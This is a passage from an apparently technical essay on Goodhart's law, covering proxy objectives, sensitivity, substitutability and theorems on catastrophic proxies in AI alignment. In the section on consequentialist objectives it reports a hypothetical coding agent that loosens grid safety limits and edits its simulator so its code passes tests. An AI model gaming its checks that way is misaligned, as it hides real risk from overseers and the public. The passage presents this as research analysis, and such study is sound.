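| (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 0.08 | 1.44 |

Someone who starts at (2, 4) gains at first from an optimizer that maximizes x, because x is the more sensitive attribute. Their utility peaks at (3.32, 3.32), where the sensitivities are equal, and is back to its starting level at (4, 2). When y reaches 0, each unit of budget moved from y to x removes 19 times as much utility as it adds.

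Sensitivity also explains the earlier case, with U = x + 2y and 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, in which the best state had an attribute at its floor. At that state, the omitted attribute x has a sensitivity of 0.18, and y, which the proxy includes, has a sensitivity of 0.24. Since x is less sensitive than y even at its floor, every cut to x along the edge of the feasible region raised utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the measure to choose a proxy. The proxy covers the J attributes with the highest sensitivities in the starting state, and equals U with the other attributes held at their starting values. They prove that, near the start, an efficient optimizer (one that wastes nothing) raises true utility whenever it raises this proxy. The guarantee is only local because sensitivities change as the state changes. At (2, 4) the right proxy is x, but at (4, 2) it is y, so the person has to keep switching.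 Neth objects that this method requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and that they adopted a proxy because they couldn't do this.

### Proposition 1

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reason that optimization turns harmful when exchanges that start out worthwhile become counterproductive. That can happen because extra units of an attribute add less and less utility or because they cost more and more, and sensitivity falls in both cases. Their Proposition 1 says that the compactness condition holds if

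1. the sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute grows, and tends to 0;
2. U and C are both additively separable, meaning that each is a sum of functions of single attributes;
3. the marginal cost of every attribute is everywhere at least some fixed positive number η.

The reason is easiest to see if we measure each attribute i by cᵢ, the part of the cost C that comes from it. The third hypothesis ensures that cᵢ can take any real value. On this scale, the cost limit caps the sum of the cᵢ, and the slope of utility in cᵢ is the sensitivity of attribute i. Since that slope never rises as cᵢ increases, utility is a sum of concave functions.

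A state that starts out affordable and keeps moving in a straight line on the cost scale eventually exhausts the budget if the sum of the cᵢ rises. If the sum doesn't rise, some attributes are falling, and together they free at least as much budget as the rising attributes use. The sensitivity of a falling attribute never drops below its starting level, while that of a rising attribute tends to 0. So beyond some point, each unit of budget moved from falling to rising attributes loses at least a units of utility and gains at most b, where b < a. Utility then falls without bound, by at least a − b per unit moved.

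Every ray therefore leaves the set of feasible states with utility at least u. On the cost scale this set is closed and convex, and a closed convex set that contains no ray is bounded. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof follows rays in the attributes themselves. There the set need not be convex, so it could be unbounded without containing a ray. Changing to the cost scale closes this gap in their proof. By the third hypothesis, an attribute changes by at most 1/η per unit of cost, so the set is bounded in the attributes too.

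The example of the two bank accounts shows why sensitivity has to tend to 0, rather than just never rise. With U = x + y and x + y ≤ 0, both sensitivities are 1 everywhere, and the compactness condition fails.

The standing example satisfies the compactness condition but not the third hypothesis. The marginal cost of y is 2^y times ln 2, which approaches 0 as y falls, so no η satisfies that hypothesis. Lowering y below 0 frees at most 1 unit of budget in total, which allows very little additional x, while each unit of y lost still reduces utility by a full unit. The condition in Proposition 1 is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

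Without the third hypothesis, the proposition would be false. A counterexample with the same budget is U = 2^(x/2) + 2^(y/2). The sensitivity of x is 1/(2 · 2^(x/2)), which falls toward 0 as x rises, and the first two hypotheses hold. But U is never below 0, so the compactness condition fails. The best feasible state has U = 6.32, and an optimizer that maximizes x leaves the person with at least 4.47 however low the floor of y is. As y falls, its marginal utility vanishes along with its marginal cost, so cutting a low y further barely changes U or the budget left for x.

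### One exchange, two utilities

The simplest comparison uses a linear budget, where a state is feasible when x + y ≤ 0. Both attributes have a floor of −10 and the proxy is x, so the optimizer ends at (10, −10).

If U = x + y, this is the case of the two bank accounts on a smaller scale, and true utility ends at 0, its highest feasible value. Now let

U = −e^(−x) − e^(−y),

where e is about 2.718. This function also rises with each attribute, and the best feasible state is (0, 0), where U = −2. The table gives both utilities at the proxy optimum for three floors:

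| floor of y | end state | x + y | −e^(−x) − e^(−y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1, −1) | 0 | −3.09 |
| −5 | (5, −5) | 0 | −148 |
| −10 | (10, −10) | 0 | −22,026 |

Starting from (0, 0), raising x can add at most 1 to the exponential utility, because −e^(−x) only rises from −1 towards 0, while lowering y can reduce utility by any amount. The sensitivities of x and y are e^(−x) and e^(−y), so at (10, −10) the sensitivity of y is nearly half a billion times that of x. The example meets all three hypotheses of Proposition 1, with η = 1.

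Both utilities are concave, and neither has a lower bound. The optimizer makes the same exchange in both cases, and y ends at the same extreme value.

### Concavity without a floor

A strictly increasing concave function f on the whole real line can't have a lower bound. To prove this, take any two points a < b. The average slope between them,

m = (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a),

is positive because f is strictly increasing. A concave function is at least as steep further to the left, so the average slope between any x < a and a is at least m. Therefore

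f(x) ≤ f(a) − m(a − x).

The right-hand side is a straight line that falls without limit as x decreases without limit, and f stays on or below it. For a function of several attributes, the same argument works for each attribute with the others held fixed.

If an attribute y has diminishing returns at every level and no minimum level, losing it can reduce utility without limit, because each further unit lost matters at least as much as the one lost before it. Neth's complaint that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lower bound therefore applies equally to concavity on the whole real line. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume both conditions when they turn to remedies.

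A utility function with a lower bound must either fail to be concave somewhere or be defined only above some minimum value of x. The sigmoid is not concave for negative x, where each further loss reduces utility by less than the one before. The square root of x is concave and never falls below 0, but it is defined only for x ≥ 0.

The proof holds the other attributes fixed, however, while an optimizer changes them. The function x + y is concave and has no lower bound, yet the owner of the bank accounts loses nothing when money moves from one to the other. Concavity sets a minimum on the utility lost by reducing one attribute, but it doesn't determine how much utility is gained by using the freed budget on the others.

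### The share that survives an omission

Economists have a standard family of functions for varying how well one good makes up for another. With n attributes, all with floors at 0, let

U = (mean of sᵢ^r)^(1/r).

The number r sets how easily attributes substitute for each other. At r = 1, U is the plain average, and the attributes are perfect substitutes. As r falls towards 0, U approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of all the attributes. As r falls towards minus infinity, U approaches the smallest attribute, and the attributes become perfect complements, like left and right shoes. The family is called "constant elasticity of substitution" because a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of one attribute always makes a person cut its relative quantity by the same percentage, about 1/(1 − r).

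Suppose the attributes share a fixed budget B, with each unit of any attribute using up one unit. For r up to 1, the best the person can do is to split the budget equally, so that every attribute, and U itself, equals B/n. Now leave one attribute out of the proxy, and suppose the optimizer splits the budget equally among the other n − 1. The omitted attribute ends at 0, the others rise to B/(n − 1), and for r between 0 and 1

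U = ((n − 1)/n)^(1/r) · B/(n − 1).

Dividing by B/n gives the share of the best attainable utility that survives:

share = ((n − 1)/n)^(1/r − 1).

| utility | share kept, n = 2 | share kept, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1 (average) | 100% | 100% |
| r = 0.5 | 50% | 99% |
| r = 0.1 | 0.2% | 91% |
| geometric mean (product) | 0 | 0 |
| minimum | 0 | 0 |

Every function in the table is concave, and in every row the omitted attribute ends at 0. The share nevertheless runs from everything to nothing, so what decides the outcome is how well the attributes substitute for each other. (The plain product of the attributes isn't concave, but it ranks all states as the geometric mean does, and it also ends at 0.)

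These percentages are meaningful even to someone who rejects numerical utility. In this family, doubling every attribute doubles U, so a share of 50 per cent describes an end state exactly as good as the best state reachable with half the budget. That comparison holds under any increasing transformation of U.

The right-hand column looks reassuring because each attribute is only a hundredth of what matters. If the proxy includes a fraction q of the attributes, the person keeps a share of q^(1/r − 1). With 90 of the 100 attributes left out, that share is 10 per cent at r = 0.5 and one part in a billion at r = 0.1. Neth's Minimal Balance, the condition that every best state has some omitted attribute above its floor, holds for every r below 1 in this example. With two attributes and r = 0.99, it guarantees a loss, but the loss is only 0.7 per cent.

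The total losses in the last two rows also depend on floors at exactly 0. With n = 2 and a budget of 2, so that the best state is (1, 1), a small floor under the omitted attribute makes a large difference:

| utility | floor at 0 | floor at 0.1 | floor at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| r = 0.5 | 50% | 72% | 93% |
| r = 0.1 | 0.2% | 49% | 88% |
| geometric mean | 0 | 44% | 87% |
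| minimum | 0 | 10% | 50% |

Guaranteeing the neglected attribute at least 5 per cent of the budget raises the share of utility retained at r = 0.1 from almost nothing to about half. When attributes are poor substitutes, most of the loss occurs as the neglected attribute gets close to 0.

### When the extreme is better

Concavity of utility also does not settle whether gains in one attribute make up for losses in another. At r = 2, U is the square root of the mean of the squared attributes, which is a convex function. With two attributes and a budget of 2, the balanced state (1, 1) has U = 1, and (2, 0) has U = 1.41. Someone with this utility would rather play one instrument well than two badly. An optimizer that maximizes x and ignores y reaches (2, 0), which is one of the two best states for them.

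The point (1, 1) has equal sensitivities for x and y, yet it is the worst way to spend the whole budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when U is concave and C is convex, a state that uses up the budget and has equal sensitivities across all attributes is the best feasible state. The example shows why their result needs U to be concave.

The shape of the budget matters as much as the shape of U. Suppose the budget limits the sum of the attributes raised to a power p, so that a higher p makes an attribute more expensive the more of it there already is. As long as r is positive and no greater than p, the share becomes

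q^(1/r − 1/p).

The recommender example has r = 1, p = 2 and half of its attributes in the proxy. The formula gives 0.5^(1/2), or 71 per cent, which matches the 14.14 out of 20 found earlier. The designer regards the four attributes as perfect substitutes but still loses utility, because the budget doesn't exchange them at a constant rate. Even a convex utility with r = 2 keeps only 89 per cent when the budget has p = 3 and the proxy omits one of two attributes. Concave utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss.

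### Arguments for diminishing returns and for complements

None of this establishes which shape people's values have. *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, shows how much an optimizer's behaviour depends on that shape. Armstrong imagines 1,005 variables, none of which can go below 0. The agent knows that people value 5 of them and roughly 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has 1,000 units of budget to invest, with diminishing returns on every variable.

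If the agent maximizes the average of the 5 known variables, it puts 200 units into each, which raises each to only about 14, and ignores everything else. Armstrong then tells it to maximize the expected average of all 105 variables that people care about. He also makes some of the unknown variables "stiff", meaning they need 40 times as much investment to reach the same value. The agent now invests in the ordinary unknown variables but leaves the stiff ones barely above 0. Diminishing returns on each variable don't prevent this, because gains on variables that need less investment make up for the stiff variables' low values in the average.

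The behaviour changes when Armstrong replaces the average with the minimum. Once there are about 40 stiff variables, there is about a 99 per cent chance that people care about at least one of them, and the agent has to raise all 1,005 variables. Armstrong finds this far closer to what people would want. He uses a minimum because he believes that human value is fragile, a phrase associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He offers the minimum as the simplest way to encode that belief and says that a softer version would also work, so the example shows what follows from low substitutability but does not give evidence for it.

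In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong proposes that utility takes different shapes for three groups of variables. Some variables are roughly linear, and people can trade them off against each other. Others, such as the existence of conscious minds, are necessary, and if one of them goes negative, the linear variables add nothing to utility. A third group, which includes suffering, is disastrous when negative, and Armstrong gives each variable v in it the term −e^(−v), the same form as in the exponential example above. A variable can belong to two groups. Happiness, for example, might be linear in ordinary conditions and disastrous below some critical level.

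He argues that putting a variable in the wrong group causes a Goodhart effect of its own, even though the objective mentions every variable, whereas errors in the weights usually do much less harm. A two-attribute case supports this. Let U = x − e^(−y), with x + y ≤ 0 and the floor of y at −10, so that the best state is (0, 0) with U = −1. In the next table, both proxies give x twice its proper weight, but only the second treats y as linear:

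| proxy | end state | U |
|---|---|---|
| 2x − e^(−y) | (0.69, −0.69) | −1.31 |
| 2x + y | (10, −10) | −22,016 |

Armstrong also argues in the 2021 post against maximizing the minimum of several candidate utility functions. The minimum leaves out what people know about trade-offs, so an agent maximizing it may give up an unlimited amount of something good for a tiny chance of improving whatever is currently worst. The same objection applies to treating all attributes as perfect complements, since almost nobody would give up every other good for a slight increase in the scarcest one.

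In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider how much of its potential value the future is likely to achieve if humanity survives. They suggest that this value may be the product of fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so that doing badly on any one of them is enough to lose most of the value. For example, a future full of happy and free clones could still fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity.

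In the toy model, a future's value is the product of several factors, each a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of the factors stays near 1/2 however many there are, but the expected product halves with each new factor. With five factors it is about 0.03. A five-factor future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of 0.48. About 1.5 per cent of futures reach at least half of the 99.9th-percentile value.

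Moorhouse and MacAskill support the model with two comparisons. The first is that personal wealth seems to be distributed roughly like a product of several causes. This shows that causes can multiply, but not how much people value several ends together. The second is that a person whose life goes very well except for chronic pain or severe depression may have well-being closer to the median than to that of the best lives. This does bear on value, but a median life is far from worthless, so the comparison supports poor substitution more than it supports a product in which one missing factor reduces the total value to zero.

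The model's result also depends on how many factors one counts. Dividing one factor into two independent ones halves the expected value, even if nobody's values have changed. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply to the essay, supposes that there are hundreds of factors, in which case the average future might hold around 10^(−20) of the value of a near-best one. Without a principled way to count factors, a figure like that depends mostly on how one chooses to list them.

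In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, the factors are independent draws, with no budget or optimizer to push any of them down. If an optimizer ignored one factor and drove it to 0, the product would be 0 whatever happened to the others, and 0 is the value of extinction on the model's scale. With multiplicative value, the minimisation theorem therefore proves total loss when the floors are at 0, but not the unlimited loss in the exponential example.

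They also argue that views without any such complementarity can be just as demanding. On what they call linear views, achievable value grows in proportion to resources, and each region of space contributes separately, so a good use of one galaxy can make up for a bad use of another. But the best use of a given amount of matter and energy may be far more valuable than almost any other use, in which case a civilization that puts its resources into something else would still lose nearly all the achievable value. Similarly, the person with U = x + 20y can always make up for less y with more x, but needs 20 units of x to replace each unit of y.

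Moorhouse and MacAskill also observe that a smooth concave function is almost straight over small changes, which limits how much diminishing returns can explain. Suppose two attributes each start at A, an optimizer can shift up to 10 units from the second to the first, and a person's utility U is the sum of the square roots of the two totals. If A is 10, maximizing the first attribute eliminates the second and reduces U by 29 per cent. If A is 1,000, the same shift reduces U by about 0.001 per cent.

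## Catastrophe: results that hold for bounded utility

Theorem 2 derives unlimited losses by assuming that true utility has no lower bound. Someone who thinks there is a limit to how bad things can get will reject that assumption, but a limited loss can still be a catastrophe. A theorem about catastrophe under bounded utility therefore has to specify what level of true utility counts as catastrophic. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* treats the definition of catastrophe as a philosophical question in its own right. In 2026, two groups of researchers chose definitions and proved results that hold for bounded utility. The catastrophes in their models must therefore result from something other than unbounded utility.

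### Catastrophe as a level of utility

Cross and colleagues imagine researchers who train an agent and then let it optimize the world. The researchers can't make the agent's objective match true utility exactly, but they can guarantee that it meets some test of closeness, which the paper calls a proxy condition.

An optimizer in this model turns a starting probability distribution over states into a new one for each level k of optimizing power. At k = 0, the distribution stays the same. As k rises, the expected value of the proxy never falls, and as k grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states where the proxy is close to its highest value. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies each state's probability by e^(k × proxy) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

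Let η be a number at or above the lowest true utility of any state and below the highest. A proxy is η-catastrophic if, for every starting distribution and every optimizer,

lim sup E[U] ≤ η as k → ∞,

which means that expected true utility eventually settles at or below η, or at least never again rises above it by any fixed amount. When η is the lowest true utility of any state, the proxy is simply catastrophic.

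The definition leaves the choice of η open, so the word "catastrophic" doesn't indicate how severe a loss is until η is specified. In the standing example, the proxy 1.5x + y ends at (3.58, 3), where U = 6.58. The proxy is therefore 6.6-catastrophic, although the person loses only 0.06 from the best attainable utility of 6.64. The gap between the highest true utility and η is the minimum regret, not the maximum as Cross and colleagues describe it, because true utility ends at η or lower.

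The phrase "every optimizer" makes the definition strict. If a proxy has two optima, one wonderful and one terrible, some optimizer will pick the wonderful one, so the proxy isn't catastrophic. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, Cross suggests reading this as a model in which people can steer the choice of optimizer, which should work in their favour. The strict definition makes a proof that a catastrophic proxy exists stronger, but it makes a proof that none exists weaker, because a bad outcome may still be possible.

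### One wrong state in a finite world

In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, |X|. True utility and the proxy both lie between 0 (the worst imaginable) and 1 (the best imaginable). The researchers guarantee that the two functions differ on at most a fraction β of the states.

Suppose that true utility U is not constant and that U < 1 at every state. Then a catastrophic proxy exists if and only if β ≥ 1/|X|. If β < 1/|X|, the test allows no disagreements, so only true utility passes. If β ≥ 1/|X|, we can construct a catastrophic proxy by changing the value of the worst state to 1 and leaving all other values the same, which makes the worst state the proxy's only optimum.

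Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two trains approaching a junction with two switches. Each switch sends its train straight on (a) or makes it turn (b). Turning slows a train, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| switches | true utility | catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| aa (neither train turns) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| ab (only the second train turns) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| ba (only the first train turns) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
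| bb (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four states, so it passes any test with β of at least 1/4. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, so a test that excludes every catastrophic proxy has to rule out disagreement rates as low as one in a million.

If m states are perfect (U = 1) and true utility takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy exists if and only if β ≥ (m + 1)/|X|. The threshold rises with m because no proxy can rate a state above 1, so raising the worst state to 1 only ties it with the perfect ones. To make the worst state the only optimum, the proxy must also rate all m perfect states below 1.

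The definition of catastrophic excludes some proxies that can still lead to a crash. Suppose the people at the railway rated aa at 1 instead of 0.9. A proxy that is wrong only about the crash would then have two optima, aa and bb. It wouldn't be catastrophic by the definition, but some optimizers would still crash the trains.

In this version, true utility falls to its minimum because the proxy can take any values on the few states where the test allows an error, and because an optimizer with unlimited power will find that error wherever it is. Nothing here corresponds to an attribute with a floor.

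### A spike in a continuous world

Catastrophic proxies can exist even when the proxy and true utility are both continuous, although continuity prevents the two from differing at only a single point. In the continuous version, a state is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, and both functions have a lowest value of 0 and a highest value of 1. For a state drawn at random from some probability density, the proxy is guaranteed to differ from true utility by more than α with probability less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy satisfying this guarantee exists for every such true utility function and for all α and β between 0 and 1, however small.

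The construction has three steps.

1. Trim true utility slightly at both ends, so that it runs from λ to 1 − λ, where λ is at most half of α. The result differs from true utility by less than the tolerance everywhere.
2. At a state b where true utility is 0, add a narrow spike that rises to 1. The trimming ensures that b is the only optimum, because the states that people like best now score only 1 − λ.
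3. At some other state, add a narrow spike that drops to 0, so that the proxy has the full range of values. Make both spikes so thin that random tests land in them with probability less than β.

Take a world with a single number x and U = x, and let α be 0.1 and β be 0.01. The test draws states uniformly. The proxy runs from 0.05 to 0.95 outside the spikes, and each spike extends 0.003 from its centre. The upward spike is at x = 0, the worst state, and the downward one is at x = 0.5. Together they cover 0.9 per cent of the states, so the proxy passes. A Boltzmann optimizer that starts from a uniform distribution produces roughly the following:

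| optimizing power k | expected true utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.13 |
| 300 | 0.002 |

At moderate power the optimizer does nearly as well as possible, because the broad region of good states outweighs the tiny spike. At higher power the small difference between scores of 0.95 and 1 matters more than the difference in size. Someone who saw only the first three rows would have no warning of the results in the last three.

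Limiting the proxy's slope would exclude this example. If the slope were at most 10, any proxy with a value of 1 at x = 0 would differ from U by more than 0.1 on about 8 per cent of the states, and the test would reject it. But the limit helps much less in many dimensions, where even a wide spike fills almost none of the space. In 100 dimensions, a ball with a radius of just under 0.5 fits inside the space of states and fills less than one part in 10^69 of it. A spike that wide needs a slope of only about 2, and no feasible number of random tests would find it.

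The theorem assumes that the tests follow a probability density. If there is only one worst state and the researchers know which it is, they can test it every time, and then no proxy that passes is fully catastrophic. But for every η above 0, some proxy with a spike right beside that state is still η-catastrophic.

Testing fails here because it limits how often the proxy is wrong but not the size of its worst error. The bound of 2ε on lost utility from an earlier section doesn't apply, because it requires the proxy to be within ε of true utility everywhere, and the error at the tip of the spike is 1.

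### Proxies that mention everything and weigh it wrongly

The version closest to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model again defines utility in terms of attributes. True utility is a continuous, strictly increasing function of n attributes, and the researchers guarantee that the agent's objective is also a continuous, strictly increasing function of all n. Cross and colleagues call such objectives tradeoff proxies because they can differ from true utility only in how they trade attributes off against each other.

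When the set of feasible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some state on the Pareto frontier has true utility of at most η (their Theorem 6.1).

One direction is easy. At any state where one attribute could rise without another falling, a tradeoff proxy could rise too, so its optimum must be on the frontier. If every frontier state is worth more than η, the end state is too. For the other direction, the proof takes any frontier state and constructs a strictly increasing function whose only maximum over the feasible set is at that state. The construction bends one of the function's level surfaces so that it touches the feasible set only at that point.

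In the standing example, linear proxies are enough to see this. The frontier is the curved edge from (0, 4.25) to (4.25, 0), and changing the weights moves the optimum along it:

| proxy | end state | U = x + y |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |
| 4x + y | (4.00, 2.00) | 6.00 |
| 9x + y | (4.17, 1.00) | 5.17 |
| 19x + y | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |
| 100x + y | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

True utility is lowest at the two ends of the frontier, where it is 4.25. An η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy therefore exists for every η from 4.25 up to the maximum, but not for any η below 4.25. As long as the proxy rises with both happiness and beauty, no weighting of the two can reduce this person's true utility below 4.25.

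The proxy 19x + y includes beauty, yet it leads to exactly the same state as the proxy x, which omits it. More generally, in the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the optimum of a subset proxy is always on the Pareto frontier. Suppose some feasible state had more of one attribute than the optimum and no less of any other. If the proxy depends on that attribute, the new state scores higher, which is a contradiction. If it doesn't, the new state is also an optimum, but with an omitted attribute above its floor, which the exchange argument rules out. So when the feasible set is closed and bounded, Theorem 6.1 provides, for every end state that an omission can cause, a proxy that omits nothing and leads to the same state, which means that allowing omissions doesn't make the worst case any worse.

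Omitting y from the proxy makes the worst case much easier to reach. With the floor of y at −10, a proxy that omits y ends at (4.32, −10) without any further error. A linear proxy that includes y ends there only if it weights x more than 20,000 times as heavily as y. With the floor at −100, the ratio has to be about 2.5 × 10^31, an error no designer would make by misjudging how much beauty matters.

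How large an error in the proxy must be to cause catastrophe depends on the shape of the budget constraint. In the earlier example with x + y ≤ 0, U = −e^(−x) − e^(−y) and floors at −10, the best state is (0, 0), where U = −2. The proxy 1.01x + y overweights x by 1 per cent, and its maximum is at (10, −10), where U is about −22,026. Because the budget line is straight, any difference between the weights on x and y, however small, puts a linear proxy's maximum at one end of the line.

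Total catastrophe, in which true utility falls to the lowest level of any feasible state, needs an unusual feasible set. Cross and colleagues prove that some pair of increasing functions produces it if and only if there is a state that can't be compared with any other, meaning that every alternative is better in one attribute and worse in another. They picture a rhombus stretched from top left to bottom right, such as the one with corners (−2, 2), (0.5, 0.5), (2, −2) and (−0.5, −0.5). If true utility is U = x + 2y, the best corner is (−2, 2), with U = 2, and the worst is (2, −2), with U = −2. The proxy 2x + y picks (2, −2). Cross and colleagues call such regions possible but not very natural. Such regions can't occur in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model unless only one state is feasible, because the state with every attribute at its floor is worse than all the others.

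Misweighing does no harm in some equally unnatural regions. If x and y could each take any value from 0 to 4 independently, the frontier would be the single state (4, 4), and every tradeoff proxy would lead to it.

Whether an attribute reaches an extreme depends on the proxy. With 4x + y, neither attribute does, but with 19x + y, beauty ends at its minimum even though every unit of it raises the proxy. Cross and colleagues make the same point with an agent that runs a restaurant and values both meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objectives that increase with both lead it to sacrifice satisfaction completely.

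### Existence and likelihood

All these results establish that a catastrophic proxy exists among those that pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. They call the spiked proxy "not particularly natural" and expect that, with a strict test, the most natural proxies will be well aligned with what people want.

The railway example shows how different the two questions can be. Suppose, for illustration, that training gets exactly one of the four states wrong, that each state is equally likely to be the wrong one, and that the proxy assigns that state a random value between 0 and 1.

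| state the optimizer chooses | probability | true utility |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 75% | 0.9 |
| ab | 20% | 0.7 |
| ba | 2.5% | 0.4 |
| bb (crash) | 2.5% | 0.0 |

The crash happens only if the error falls on the worst state and pushes its value above 0.9. Most errors either have no effect or delay one train.

The same assumption gives a worse forecast when there are more states. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so an error rate of 1 per cent means about ten wrong values. If the best setting is worth 0.9, the chance that at least one wrong value exceeds it is roughly two in three. With 20 switches there are about 10,000 wrong values, and at least one is practically certain to exceed it. The optimizer then picks the setting with the highest wrong value, which amounts to picking a setting at random. On average this returns true utility to the baseline, as in the heavy-tailed models of an earlier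 section, instead of taking it to the minimum. Whether a random setting is a catastrophe depends on how good the average setting is.

Any such calculation needs a probability distribution over proxies, which the theorems don't include. Cross and colleagues consider one that favours simple functions, since there is evidence that machine learning does. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, or formally on the choice of a universal Turing machine, and that choice can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily high or low. They conclude that a result about likelihood would need a further assumption about which functions count as simple for a given training process.

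### What an arbitrary objective yields

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy assume a probability distribution over true utility and the environment instead of over the proxy. An agent chooses a policy (a complete plan of behaviour), and the environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy. Every outcome has a true utility between −1 and 1. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns anything about the environment. The agent then learns the environment and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy value. The objective is "consequentialist" because it depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them.

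The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the highest expected true utility of any policy chosen without information about the environment or about true utility.
- The primordial value is the highest expected true utility that results from maximizing an objective chosen without such information, by an agent that does know the environment.

If a random, untrained network controls a humanoid robot's joints, the robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random function of its camera images, however, will do everything it can to produce the highest-scoring images, and the resulting world may look nothing like ours.

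Marklund and colleagues call expected true utility catastrophic if it falls below a threshold T. This threshold is at most the contemporary value, and at least the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of true utility under the best uninformed objective. They assume that the primordial value is at least 0 and have in mind cases where it is close to 0, so a catastrophe in their sense can lie near the middle of the scale from −1 to 1, and an agent that minimised true utility could do much worse.

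Their practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and edits the simulator so that the code still passes. The number of outages falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An agent that made random changes would get almost none of them accepted.

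### The information requirement

The main theorem has two conditions. The true utilities of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and true utility is independent of what the agent is able to bring about. If expected true utility is nevertheless at least T, then

I ≥ (1/a) · D(T, q).

Here I is the mutual information between true utility and the proxy. It sets a lower limit on how many bits any message of fixed length has to contain if the agent is to build the proxy from it. The number a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the probability, averaged over environments, that an agent aiming for that outcome gets it. The number q is the lower end of the permitted range for T, and

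D(T, q) = T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q)).

Read in reverse, the theorem implies that every proxy with less information than this leads to catastrophe in expectation.

This is because the proxy is in effect a ranked list of outcomes, and the agent goes down the list until it finds one it can attain. If each outcome is attainable with probability 1/1,000, the agent has to go down about a thousand places on average, and the designer doesn't know in advance where it will stop. So the whole top of the list has to consist largely of safe outcomes. D(T, q) is the number of bits needed to make one entry safe often enough, and 1/a is roughly the number of entries.

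Marklund and colleagues work through a toy case in which every outcome is either safe, with utility 1, or unsafe, with utility 0, and there q can be the primordial value itself. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe and T is 0.5. Then D is about 4 bits, and the requirement depends almost entirely on attainability:

| attainability of each outcome | bits required |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 1/1,000 | 4,000 |
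| 1/1,000,000,000 | 4 billion (half a gigabyte) |

They suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent. An outcome there is the full record of everything the agent will observe, which might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But specifying an outcome in full takes far more bits than singling out a safe one. D grows only with the logarithm of 1/q, so for D to reach a terabyte when T is 0.5, q would have to be around 2^(−16 trillion). The other factor supports their conclusion better, because an agent can almost never reproduce one exact record of that length.

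That factor is enormous only if the designer can't describe outcomes in groups. Under independence, nobody can infer one outcome's utility from another's, so nobody can tell the agent to avoid blackouts in general. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same utility, and utilities are independent between groups. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the attainability of a group.

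They argue that this changes little because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In the extreme case they consider, the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, so the group is no easier to attain than any one member. The requirement depends heavily on this assumption. For example, a group might contain a million outcomes, each attainable with probability 1/1,000. If they are all attainable in the same circumstances, the group's attainability is also 1/1,000, and the requirement is 4,000 bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, the agent can almost certainly reach at least one, and the requirement falls to 4 bits. "The lights stay on" seems closer to the independent case, since there are many separate ways to keep a grid running.

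### How much rests on the gap

No one seems to have published a reply to the paper yet. The most obvious assumption to challenge is that the contemporary value is well above the primordial value. If it weren't, there would be no room for a threshold between them.

In the toy case, the gap is an assumption. Outcomes are safe with one probability, policies are safe with a higher probability, and a safe policy leads to a safe outcome by construction. The contemporary value is then the higher probability and the primordial value is the lower one. The toy case shows that a gap is consistent with the rest of the model, but it gives no reason to expect one in the real world.

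The inequality doesn't include the contemporary value. The information requirement concerns doing better than an arbitrary objective, and it would hold even if the present were terrible. Suppose the primordial value is 0.001 and the contemporary value is 0.0005. A designer who can't supply enough bits still fails to reach 0.5, but the agent may leave people no worse off than they were. To get from "little better than an arbitrary objective" to "much worse than now", we also have to assume that the contemporary value is far above the primordial value. Neth's Actual Balance plays the same role in the attribute model, where it adds the premise that the present is better to a result about an optimizer's end state.

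The robot example is a persuasive argument for the gap when an agent can rearrange almost anything, because people depend on a narrow range of temperatures, chemicals and institutions that most objectives give the agent no reason to preserve. The example is much less persuasive when the agent has modest powers, since nearly everything it can bring about resembles the present. The gap is therefore partly a claim about capability, as the assumption of strictly increasing cost was.

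Given the gap, the independence conditions explain why a little information isn't enough. The bad result still occurs when utility is bounded, because it is what a nearly arbitrary choice among attainable outcomes produces. The outcomes have no attributes, so the result doesn't depend on driving one to its minimum.

### Limited optimization

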